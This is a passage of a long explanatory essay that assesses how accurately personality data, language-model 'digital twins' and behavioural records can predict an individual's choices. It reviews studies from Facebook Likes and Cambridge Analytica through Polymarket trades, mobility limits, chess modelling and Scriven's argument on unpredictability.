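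The 0.3 in this example may be too high for a single kind of behaviour. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, compared the questionnaire scores of 601 Italian Facebook users with ten years of their recorded Likes, sorted into 20 topics. The strongest average correlation was −0.15, between conscientiousness and liking pages about musicians and entertainment. Extraversion correlated 0.12 with liking nightclubs, and openness 0.11 with liking arts and culture. Agreeableness and emotional stability had average correlations weaker than 0.10 with every topic. With 0.15 in place of 0.3, the inferred trait would explain about 0.4% of the variation. But the questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and a longer one might have given somewhat stronger correlations.

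Links between traits and behaviour can also look stronger than they are when studies rely on people's own reports of both. *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of "dark" traits such as narcissism. Participants who scored high on these traits said they were ruder online, but when the researchers analysed about 57,000 Reddit comments by the participants, they found no measurable link between the traits and rudeness.

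Predicting a single choice from a trait is difficult partly because, as Kyllonen and Kell explain, a trait describes what someone typically does over a long period. It should therefore predict the average of many choices better than any one of them. A single choice, such as whether Ines renews on Friday, also depends on the situation. This may help explain why interviews and survey answers improved Park and colleagues' predictions of traits but not of what people did in games for money.

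### Skipping the trait

The calculation assumes that the trait is the only link between the inferred score and the behaviour. Without that assumption, correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 are compatible with any correlation between the score and the behaviour from −0.75 to 0.99. The assumption is often false for digital traces, which carry a lot of information besides personality. Someone who likes a page about cheap train tickets may be careful with money by nature, or may have just lost a job.

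A model can use that information if it learns to predict the behaviour directly, without inferring personality first. Kosinski and colleagues did this for drinking, smoking and drug use. Shown one user and one non-user of a substance, their model could tell them apart between 65% and 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of up to 0.43 between the incomes of 2,623 Americans and predictions based on their Likes and status updates. That explains about 18% of the variation, roughly 13 times as much as the inferred trait in the example. Adding the Facebook data to demographic facts increased the variation explained by 6 to 16 percentage points. Neither study forecast a decision, because income is not a choice and the substance data recorded existing habits. But the results show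 how much a model may lose by first reducing a person's traces to five personality scores.

Youyou and colleagues found that, for some outcomes, trait scores inferred from Likes were better predictors than scores from self-report questionnaires. That would be very unlikely if Likes were only a noisier measure of the same traits. The inferred scores probably also reflected other things about the person, such as age or social circle.

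The direct method needs examples of the behaviour to learn from. The newspaper has plenty of past renewals, so it has little reason to infer personality to predict the next one. Traits are more useful where no such examples exist, or where someone wants a hint about what to say. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurance advertisements could stress security to anxious people and possible threats to calm ones. That is a proposal about uplift, and predicting traits accurately does not show that matching an advertisement to a personality makes it more persuasive.

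### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known attempt to sell this kind of profiling came from Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Republican candidates in the 2016 American election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience that year that the company had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. The company presented these profiles as a way to decide which message to show each voter.

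In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had used deception to obtain data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, which also collected information about the friends of people who took the quiz. The owners of the myPersonality data, which came from a different app, withdrew it over privacy concerns around the time of the scandal.

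The claims about prediction had less support. In 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner reported that the company's models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The Commissioner's staff also found internal messages in which employees doubted the accuracy of the predictions. Neither investigation showed that the profiles had changed anyone's vote.

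### Thorsten-4

Companies still sell personality prediction, now with language models. On 12 November 2026 the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". It uses a person's interview transcripts, emails or chats to assess 50 traits and simulate how that person might respond in different situations. The company claims 90% predictive accuracy, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, and says it checked this figure against established psychological tests and participants' later behavior. It also says it drew on more than 7,000 participants and that psychologists annotated over 35 million words.

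The 90% figure means little without a baseline and a description of what the model had to predict. Like Kosinski and colleagues' 88%, it could come from comparing pairs of people.

If millionways means that Thorsten-4 can tell whether someone is above or below average on a trait 90% of the time, it is claiming far higher accuracy than published research has found. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, that accuracy would require a correlation of about 0.95 between the model's scores and the test scores. Published studies of digital traces mostly found correlations between 0.3 and 0.4. Even when people answer the same questionnaire twice, their two sets of scores don't usually correlate that strongly; for the short test that Marengo and Settanni used, the expected correlation between two sittings is 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the trait. Interviews may reveal more than Likes do, but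 probably not enough to reach 0.95.

The company's claims about behaviour are just as hard to assess. Its launch material says that Thorsten-4 predicts intent, while its research page says that Thorsten does not infer intent. The company reports that combining the model with GPT improved assessments of what customers wanted, but does not say by how much. Millionways also says that an unnamed hedge fund began trading a $50 million portfolio on the model's signals in the second quarter of 2026. The 37% return it cites came from a test that left out trading costs, and the launch gave no figure for the fund's actual earnings.

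## Language models that answer as a particular person

A language model takes both the question and the person's record as text, so it can attempt a question nobody has asked before, whereas a model based on Facebook Likes can predict only the outcomes in its training data. Researchers make language models answer as a particular person in two main ways.

The simpler way is to put the person record in the prompt. The publisher would paste in Ines's reading history, her renewal dates and her email about the price rise, describe Friday's offer, and tell the model to answer as she would. The model itself doesn't change, so it can answer as her neighbour if given the neighbour's record instead.

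The other way is to fine-tune the model on many people's decisions. A developer shows the model part of each person's record, has it predict an answer the person gave elsewhere, and adjusts it to make that answer more likely. The fine-tuned model still needs Ines's record to predict what she will do, but it has already been trained to make such predictions for thousands of other people.

### Interviews with a thousand people

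Park and colleagues published the first version of their study in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer conducted the two-hour interviews, working through 99 scripted questions and adding about 82 follow-ups. Sociologists had written the script for another project, so it was not tailored to the test. The script began with the story of the person's life and moved on to subjects such as race and policing.

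The model in that version, GPT-4o, received the whole interview and notes it had written earlier about the person in the role of an expert, such as a psychologist or a political scientist. It was prompted to describe the kind of person who would pick each option, consider how well each option fitted this person, and then choose. It matched 68.85% of participants' answers to the General Social Survey. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own answers. Relative to that consistency, the model's accuracy was 85%, which is the study's best-known result. When the model received only demographic facts, its relative accuracy was 71%.

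Park and colleagues later ran the study again with Claude Opus 5.5, this time without the 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview.

| What Claude Opus 5.5 received | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| *For comparison: most common answer for everyone* | 59.3% |
| *For comparison: the same people two weeks later* | 79.5% |

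Demographic facts barely improved on guessing the most common answer, while the full record added another 12 points.

The newer model, Opus 5.5, matched about four percentage points more answers on average than GPT-4o. The advantage of a full record over demographics alone grew by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The two versions also used different prompts, and GPT-4o's answers varied more from run to run. Once Park and colleagues corrected for that variation, they could not tell the two models apart on this survey. This single comparison gives no sign that the benefit of personal data grows automatically as models improve.

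The model gets some of its answers directly from the interview. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The model also needed much less than the full two hours of interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave an accuracy of 68.7%, so what people said mattered far more than how they said it.

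### Twin-2K-500 and the Columbia mega-study

Park and colleagues have not made their interviews public, and many researchers use *Twin-2K-500* instead. Toubia and colleagues tested their digital twins on 88 questions they had held back from the records. The twins reached 72% accuracy, or 88% relative accuracy. But Peng and colleagues point out that Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with a model given only demographics. Many of the questions also came from well-known experiments, which may have been described in the language model's training data.

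Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, designed a test without these problems. They invited the same participants back between April and June 2025 for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or to apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, posing as each participant.

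| What GPT-4.1 received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *For comparison: random answers, no model* | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation measures how well the model's answers reproduce the order of participants' scores on each question. It is above zero even when the model has no personal information, because some participants saw different versions of a question.

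Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how the full record could improve the correlation but hardly change the accuracy. Two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, missing by one point each time. A model given their full records might answer 3 and 5, which also misses by one point each time but ranks the two people correctly. On the study's actual question about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

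To find out whether the weak average correlation was due to the model or the record, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on the same records. They gave it a large advantage by training it separately for each outcome on other participants' answers to that question, since the twins were not given those answers. Even with answers from 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people. For many of these outcomes, 500 survey answers may therefore contain little useful information, though a better method might find more than XGBoost did.

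Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on *Twin-2K-500*. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, and with its randomness set to zero, did best overall, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. All of these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what later models can do.

The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it represented. The twins also showed more factual knowledge and made more rational choices than the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

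At least one of these faults, falling back on generic answers, depends on the model and the questions. Park and colleagues checked for it in Opus 5.5 using the General Social Survey. When the model was given only a person's demographics, its answers matched the generic model's 75% of the time and the person's 61% of the time. When it was given the person's interview and survey answers, its answers matched the generic model's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time.

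### Correlations across people and across questions

Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 for personality traits with GPT-4o, about four times the average in the mega-study. Much of that difference comes from how the two teams calculate correlations. Suppose that a model gives Ines and her neighbour the same three answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Ines | Her neighbour | Model's answer for both |
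|---|---|---|---|
| News should be accurate | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I enjoy reading about sport | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| I would pay £30 a month for news | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between Ines's three answers and the model's is 0.94, and it is also 0.94 for her neighbour. The model scores so well because almost everyone agrees with the first statement and rejects the third.

One can also check, for a single statement, whether the model gives higher scores to the people who scored higher. Here it gives both people the same score every time, so its scores don't show which of them prefers sport. Peng and colleagues count this as a correlation of zero.

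Park and colleagues correlate across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlate across people for each question. The trait correlation of 0.73 that Opus 5.5 achieved from demographics alone is of the first kind, so it does not by itself show that the model could tell people apart. Its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as guessing the sample average for everyone. With the interview and survey answers, the error fell to 0.47, so the full record did help the model tell people apart. The correlation rose to 0.86, but this is not comparable with the 0.4 that researchers got from Facebook Likes, which is a correlation across people.

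### Choosing what goes into the record

Twins have achieved a higher correlation on another survey than the mega-study's 0.197. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed people every year for four decades. They tested the twins on 183 questions that they had removed from the participants' records. The correlation across people, which Peng and colleagues also measure, reached 0.590 with Qwen 3. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses as in the mega-study. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

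This result probably depends more on the test questions than on the choice of model. The questions came from the same panel as the record. The panel covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, and answers about someone's job reveal a lot about their other circumstances. In the mega-study, by contrast, the twins had to predict reactions to new experiments from old personality tests. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the panel because it resembles the data that companies already hold from loyalty schemes and repeated surveys.

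They also found that when the model received all the available information, a plain list of past questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary of the person. Giving the model more answers also raised accuracy, but most of the gain came from the most informative three quarters.

For a narrow question, a few well-chosen answers can predict a person's response better than their whole record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used the 40 shopping questions in *Twin-2K-500*, in which people see a product and its price and say whether they would buy it. These questions are the closest survey equivalent to Ines's renewal. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, was right 57.3% of the time when given the full survey history.

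Deng and colleagues then used a language model to suggest characteristics that might matter for these purchases, and tested the suggestions on 20 people and 20 products. They kept two characteristics, based on just seven survey questions in total: how much a person restrains their spending and how much they prefer distinctive brands. They also gave the model a rule for when each characteristic should affect its answer. On 30 new people and 20 new products, accuracy rose to 62.3%. When they scored the predictions against answers the same people gave in a later wave of the survey, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 62.6%.

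The larger GPT-5.4, given the full history, did not do detectably better than the small model given seven answers. An accuracy of 62% is low for a yes-or-no question that people answered the same way 85.0% of the time. The questions also did not require anyone to pay for anything.

### HugAgent: predicting a change of view

Someone trying to influence Ines needs to know what she thinks now and what would change her mind. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both. The study recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. A chatbot interviewed each participant about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where).

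In the first task, the model read part of an interview and predicted another view the person had expressed, such as whether more reliable technology would increase or reduce support for cameras. In the second, it predicted how the person responded to a new condition, such as the operators keeping footage for only two days. Participants rated their support from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the 10-point scale or one point on the 5-point scale.

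| | Current view | Response to a new condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

When predicting people's current views, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 54% of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, but it closed only 38% when predicting their responses to new conditions. GPT-4o closed 47% and 18%, respectively. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, beat the newer GPT-5.1 on both tasks. Li and colleagues did not test any model from late 2026.

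The top of the scale is uncertain too, because only 18 people repeated the study after two weeks, and Li and colleagues kept the 13 whose demographic answers matched. The 95% confidence interval for consistency on the second task runs from 80.9% to 90.4%. If the true figure were 80.9%, Sonnet 4.5 would have closed 46% of the gap instead of 38%.

Li and colleagues also swapped the interviews to see what information the models were using. With only demographics, GPT-4o scored 58.5% on current views and 39.8% on responses to new conditions. With another person's interview on the same topic, it scored 39.3% on responses to new conditions, so the improvement to 63.1% depended on having the right person's interview. With the right person's interview on a different topic, it scored 58.6% on current views, almost the same as with no interview, and 44.6% on responses to new conditions.

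They conclude that models match related statements within a topic and do not learn how a person reasons. A simpler explanation is that Ines's views on cameras may contain very little information about her views on housing rules, in which case nobody could do much better. The test did not estimate how well someone who knew her could predict one from the other. Under either explanation, a record of a person's views on one subject was of little use for predicting their views on another.

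GPT-4o's main weakness was predicting whether people would change their minds at all. On healthcare, it got this right only 49% of the time, compared with 89% for the direction of a change, and it tended to predict no change. Letting models read more of an interview raised accuracy on current views by about five points but changed accuracy on the second task by no more than one point.

A model can fail to foresee that a particular person will change her mind, yet overestimate how much a message will affect a large group. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 simulate five psychology experiments. When given only demographics, it overestimated the treatments' effects by a median factor of 8.2. Giving it each person's full record reduced that to 4.9. A little over a third of the remaining exaggeration arose because the simulated people's answers were too alike, and the standard measure divides an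 effect by how much answers vary.

### Centaur and Chiron: training on other people's decisions

Developers train chat models to be helpful and sensible, which may make them worse at imitating people who don't behave that way. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found that this training makes models fit human behaviour less well. The study also found that asking a chat model to play a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals in psychology experiments.

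Binz and colleagues had already tried fine-tuning as an alternative. Their model, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on trial-by-trial records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Fine-tuning improved its predictions, including for new people and new tasks. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build digital twins for the mega-study, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that this may be because Centaur is based on an older Llama model, or because the format of their questions differed from its training data.

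Chiron is a more recent attempt to cover a wider range of behaviour. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, built it in November 2026 from the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trained it jointly on predicting individuals' decisions, measuring their traits, and reproducing the spread of answers in published experiments.

For the first task, the researchers used more than a million decisions, mostly answers to questionnaires. They showed Chiron some of a person's answers and trained it to predict the rest. They also used personal blogs. Because blogs come without questionnaires, another language model picked out statements about the blogger's habits and preferences, hid a quarter of them, and turned those into multiple-choice questions, such as what the writer likes to do at weekends.

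To measure traits, Chiron does not write down a score as a chatbot would. After it reads a person's record, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Training gives each trait a direction in the space of such lists. The score then depends on the angle between that direction and the way this person differs from the average:

trait score = a × cos(angle) + b

The numbers a and b convert the result to the questionnaire's scale. The score is highest when the person differs from the average in exactly the direction of the trait. Ye and colleagues trained Chiron to measure in this way 109 traits and other characteristics, including values and moods.

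| | Chiron | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting decisions, averaged over 29 areas | 0.504 | 0.393–0.418 |
| Correlation with self-reported traits and moods, averaged over five datasets | 0.390 | 0.320–0.353 |
| Spread of personality scores, as a share of the real spread | 0.573 | 0.383–0.412 |

Chiron runs on a fairly small model but beat GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest general models in any of the studies discussed here. The 0.504 is not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' 72.8%, because the two tests use different questions with different numbers of options. The trait result, a correlation of 0.390, comes from people's writing and is close to what earlier researchers achieved with Facebook Likes.

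Chiron's lead over general models may come partly from having learned which answers are common, rather than from predicting individuals better. Of the 29 areas in the test, 25 also appeared in its training. The people tested were new, but Chiron was trained on thousands of other people's answers to the same questionnaires. A general model given a questionnaire for the first time lacks that advantage. The right baseline would be Chiron's own accuracy without the person record, which would show how much the record adds.

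Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on participants' own responses. It matched 75.2% of answers to the General Social Survey, more than Opus 5.5 did with the same kind of record in its prompt. It also had a smaller error than Opus 5.5 on games played for real money (0.24 compared with 0.29), but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Fine-tuning had taught it what people in general do, which made its predictions more accurate but didn't help it tell one person from another.

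### BehaviorBench: bets with real money

Most of these tests ask people what they think or what they would do. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell shares in the outcomes of events, such as whether the US central bank will cut interest rates. A public blockchain records every trade under the address of a digital wallet. Yang and colleagues tested models on 2,000 wallets, using trades up to December 2025.

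The models predicted which side of a question a wallet would end up holding and, in a separate task, whether its next trade would be a purchase or a sale. They received either a list of the wallet's recent actions or a short profile that a language model had written from those actions. In a third version, they received examples from other wallets that had behaved similarly. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on both tasks.

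| What the model received | Final position | Next trade |
|---|---|---|
| No history (model not named) | 53.13% | 52.85% |
| GPT-5.4 with recent actions | 70.75% | 75.38% |
| GPT-5.4 with a written profile | 73.20% | 69.11% |
| GPT-5.4 with similar wallets | 71.03% | 68.86% |

The improvement of more than 20 points on each task is much larger than in the surveys. However, it may not come entirely from personal data, because Yang and colleagues give a single figure for predictions without history and do not say which model produced it.

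Some of the improvement also doesn't require knowledge of the particular wallet. Examples from similar wallets helped predict the final position about as much as the wallet's own recent actions did. Finding similar wallets takes some knowledge of the original one, but the examples may also reveal how other people bet on the same event. A control test gives better evidence of individual prediction, because a profile from a random wallet worked less well than the wallet's own.

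A wallet also doesn't always represent one person, since several people may share one, one person may own many, and some belong to automated traders. Yang and colleagues filtered out wallets with suspicious bursts of activity and left out everything after December 2025, when trading volume rose sharply, perhaps because of bots. Some automated wallets probably remain, and a program that follows a fixed rule may be easier to predict than a human.

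### Why survey answers and trades give different pictures

The most important difference is how closely the record resembles what the model has to predict. A wallet's record consists of many earlier decisions of the same kind, made with the owner's own money. In the surveys, the record is mostly things people have said. Such a record works well for predicting what else they would say, especially on a related subject, and much less well for predicting what they will do.

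The economic games, where richer records did not reduce Opus 5.5's errors, fall between the two because the money was real but the record contained only people's words. On Park and colleagues' measure, which correlates across games for each person, the demographic version scored 0.56 and the versions with richer records scored between 0.45 and 0.50. The model overestimated how often people would choose what earned them the most money, and adding more information about their opinions did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that records of people's behaviour might correct it.

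Even within the trading data, the most useful record depended on the decision being predicted. A short profile of a wallet's habits best predicted its final position, which is a bit like an opinion. The list of recent actions worked better for predicting the next trade, which depends more on what the wallet has just done. In a smaller test on 100 wallets, accuracy kept rising as the list grew longer. This may partly reflect momentum. Someone who has just bought shares in five instalments may well buy a sixth, and a model can predict that without understanding anything about the person.

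The trading predictions are also harder to judge. Survey researchers can measure how consistently people answer the same questions twice, but nobody can put a trader back in the same market with the same price and the same news, so there is no way to tell how close 73.20% and 75.38% are to the best possible result.

To predict whether Ines will renew, the newspaper would learn most from what she did at earlier renewals and after earlier price rises, but it has only two renewals to go on. It could interview her for two hours about her life and her views on journalism. Judging by the economic games, the interview might greatly improve its predictions of her survey answers but do little to help it predict whether she will pay.

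## How predictable one person can be

A longer record or a better model might improve the newspaper's forecast for Ines, but some error would probably remain. She might answer the same question differently on different days. The newspaper might not know about something that matters on Friday, such as a large bill she has just received. Her life or her tastes might change after the record ends. And if she finds out about the forecast, she might react to it.

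### Inconsistency and missing information

Repeat consistency can be too low to serve as a ceiling, as in the earlier example of a person who says yes 80% of the time but gives matching answers only 68% of the time. Memory can make it too high. If the same person remembers and repeats their first answer half the time, their consistency rises to 84% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.68), although the best possible forecast of a fresh answer is still right only 80% of the time. Waiting longer before asking again makes people more likely to forget their first answer, but also more likely to change their minds.

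Some of a person's answers seem inconsistent only because the tester is missing information. Suppose that Ines answers yes to a survey question on 24 days of a 30-day month and no on the six days before payday, when she is short of money. Her answers on two random days would match only 68% of the time, but a model given her payday could predict every answer correctly.

How much error is unavoidable depends on what the model knows. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) criticises the usual practice of dividing error into fixed "reducible" and "irreducible" parts, because research keeps removing different kinds of error at different speeds.

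### Where people go

The best-known estimate of how predictable people are comes from mobile phone records. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of billing data to estimate how well the best possible method could predict a person's location from one hour to the next. The data located each call by the nearest phone mast, which covered about 3 km² on average.

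They started from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If someone is equally likely to be near any of 64 masts, it takes six yes-or-no questions to find them, so the entropy is six bits. Real people are much more regular. When the calculation included the order and length of their visits to places, the typical entropy was only 0.8 bits, equivalent to an even choice between 1.74 places.

A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy:

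entropy = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

Here Π is the highest possible accuracy and N is the number of places the person visits. H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about where the person is when it is wrong. With 64 places and a Π of 0.93, the right-hand side is 0.366 + 0.418 = 0.784 bits, close to the typical 0.8 bits. Across 45,000 people, the limit clustered around 93%, and it hardly varied with age, gender or how far people travelled.

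Nobody had predicted locations with 93% accuracy. Guessing that a person was in their usual place for that hour of the week would have been right about 70% of the time. The entropy figure was also partly an extrapolation, because the records gave no location for about 70% of a typical person's hours.

A bigger problem is that people mostly stay where they are. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) used phone location data from 604 participants in a Danish study, most of them students. The paper separated predicting where someone will be in an hour from predicting where they will go next.

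| What the model predicts | Accuracy of a simple rule | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Location in the next hour | 88.3% ("stays put") | 95.5% |
| Next place visited | 39.8% (the place that most often follows this one) | 71.1% |

People's movements are hard to predict partly because they keep going to new places. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) used data from the same Danish study and found that 20–25% of moves were to places the person had not visited before. A model that only chooses among places in a person's record will get all of these moves wrong.

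Even the estimated maximum can be exceeded. Researchers cannot observe a person's true entropy, so they put an estimate into the formula (*Predictability of Complex Systems*, 2025). *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) reports that the usual method tends to overestimate entropy, especially when records are short, which makes the calculated maximum accuracy too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) describes a study by Lu and colleagues that put the maximum at 88%, but simple models exceeded it for some people. The calculation also uses only past locations, so someone who could read Ines's calendar might exceed the maximum.

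Language models are still far from these limits. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a list of 100 places and asked where a resident of Shenzhen, China, would go next on a Monday afternoon. Its top choice was right 5.6% of the time without history from earlier days and 18.5% with six days of history. A simple rule based on how often and how recently the person had visited each place was right 33.0% of the time. Adding age, gender, occupation and income did not detectably improve GPT-5.5's accuracy. When people went somewhere new, GPT-5.5 was right 0.4% of the time, less than the 1% expected from guessing.

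The score depended heavily on the wrong options on the list. In the main test, these were the places nearest to the person, so the right answer was often the farthest one. Always choosing the farthest place would have been right about 62% of the time, more often than any model. When Wang and colleagues used popular places as the wrong options instead, GPT-5.5's accuracy on a group of 300 people rose from 21.7% to 64.3%. The people and their journeys were the same in both cases, so neither figure alone measures how predictable they were.

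### Chess moves

In chess, the model can see the whole board, which removes much of the uncertainty about the situation. Players also leave unusually long records. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with Maia, a model trained to predict the moves people make instead of the best ones. They then trained a separate version for each of 400 players on the online platform Lichess, using that player's games. They left out the opening moves when measuring accuracy, because players often repeat them.

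| Games the player had played | General model for players of similar skill | Model trained on this player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Even with 40,000 games, the personal model beat the general one by only about five points. With 1,000 games it did worse, probably because it had learned accidental details of a small sample.

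Later researchers needed much less data. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with only 20 games per player. They first trained a model on players with long records, then matched each new player to a similar one and adjusted from there. General models have improved too. Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (2026), matches 57.1% of moves using the players' skill ratings but no personal history. That figure comes from different games, so it doesn't show that personal records have stopped helping.

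Some of the remaining error must come from the players. If someone plays one move 60% of the time in a position and another move 40% of the time, even a perfect model of that player will be right only 60% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for not capturing this variability. The variability is also hard to measure from game records. After 15 moves by each side, only 0.02% of the positions in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' test had also come up in the player's training games, so there was almost no chance to see whether a player would choose the same move again.

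A small advantage in predicting each move was enough to recognise a player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by one unnamed player and picked the model that predicted the most moves. This method identified the right player 98% of the time. If 100 games contain 3,000 moves, a five-percentage-point advantage means about 150 more correct predictions, while chance typically changes the total by about 27. A model can therefore contain a lot of information about a player even if it gets two in five of her moves wrong.

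Players' mistakes were at least as distinctive as the rest of their play. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only moves that reduced a player's chance of winning by more than 10%, they identified the right player 98.9% of the time. Someone trying to manipulate a person would want to know which mistakes that person tends to make.

A model may also predict the general pattern of someone's choices better than any single choice. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against opponents outside the group. He then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight players. With one of his methods, of all 40,320 ways to pair the models with the players, the correct pairing gave the closest fit between simulated and real openings. The simulated openings still only partly matched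 the real ones, and this method did little to improve forecasts of who would win.

### Change over time and life outcomes

Chess players' habits seem fairly stable over short periods. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' models did about as well on games from the following month as on games from their training period. But a routine can also change suddenly, as it did for one person in Cuttone and colleagues' data, whose weekly pattern changed sharply when they moved to a new home in week 20. Asking people the same question two weeks apart would miss most changes of this kind, so it is weak evidence of how well a model could predict someone's choices a year ahead.

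The Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction over much longer periods. It used data from a study that followed more than 4,000 American families for 15 years, starting when a child was born. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

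To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They distinguish errors that no method could have avoided with the available data from errors in what the algorithm learned, as Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* (2024) explains. A parent's death can cause the first kind of error, because a measure such as family income would not reveal that it was coming. The published version, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that many life outcomes will be hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

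This is good evidence that a long record does not guarantee an accurate forecast. It is weaker evidence about choices, because evictions also depend on landlords and grades on teachers. The Challenge predates today's language models, which can draw on knowledge from outside the data on 4,000 families.

### Scriven's argument

Knowing everything about Ines might not be enough to predict her choice if she wants to prove the forecast wrong. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that such a person can be impossible to predict, even in principle.

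Suppose that renewing is worth £5 more to Ines than cancelling, but that surprising the publisher is worth £10 to her. She will then do the opposite of whatever it predicts. If it tells her she will renew, she cancels. Scriven's more interesting case is one in which the publisher tells her nothing, but she knows all the information it has and can work out what it implies. His argument then runs as follows:

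1. Suppose the publisher's information correctly implies that Ines will renew.
2. Ines has the same information, so she can work out that the publisher expects her to renew.
3. She wants to prove it wrong, so she cancels.
4. The prediction was therefore false, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning applies if the information implies that she will cancel. The information must therefore contain a mistake or imply no prediction. As Scriven points out, keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, because there is no correct forecast to keep secret.

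The publisher might try to allow for this by reversing its forecast, but Ines could work that out too, and she would still choose something other than the final forecast.

### Lewis and Richardson's reply

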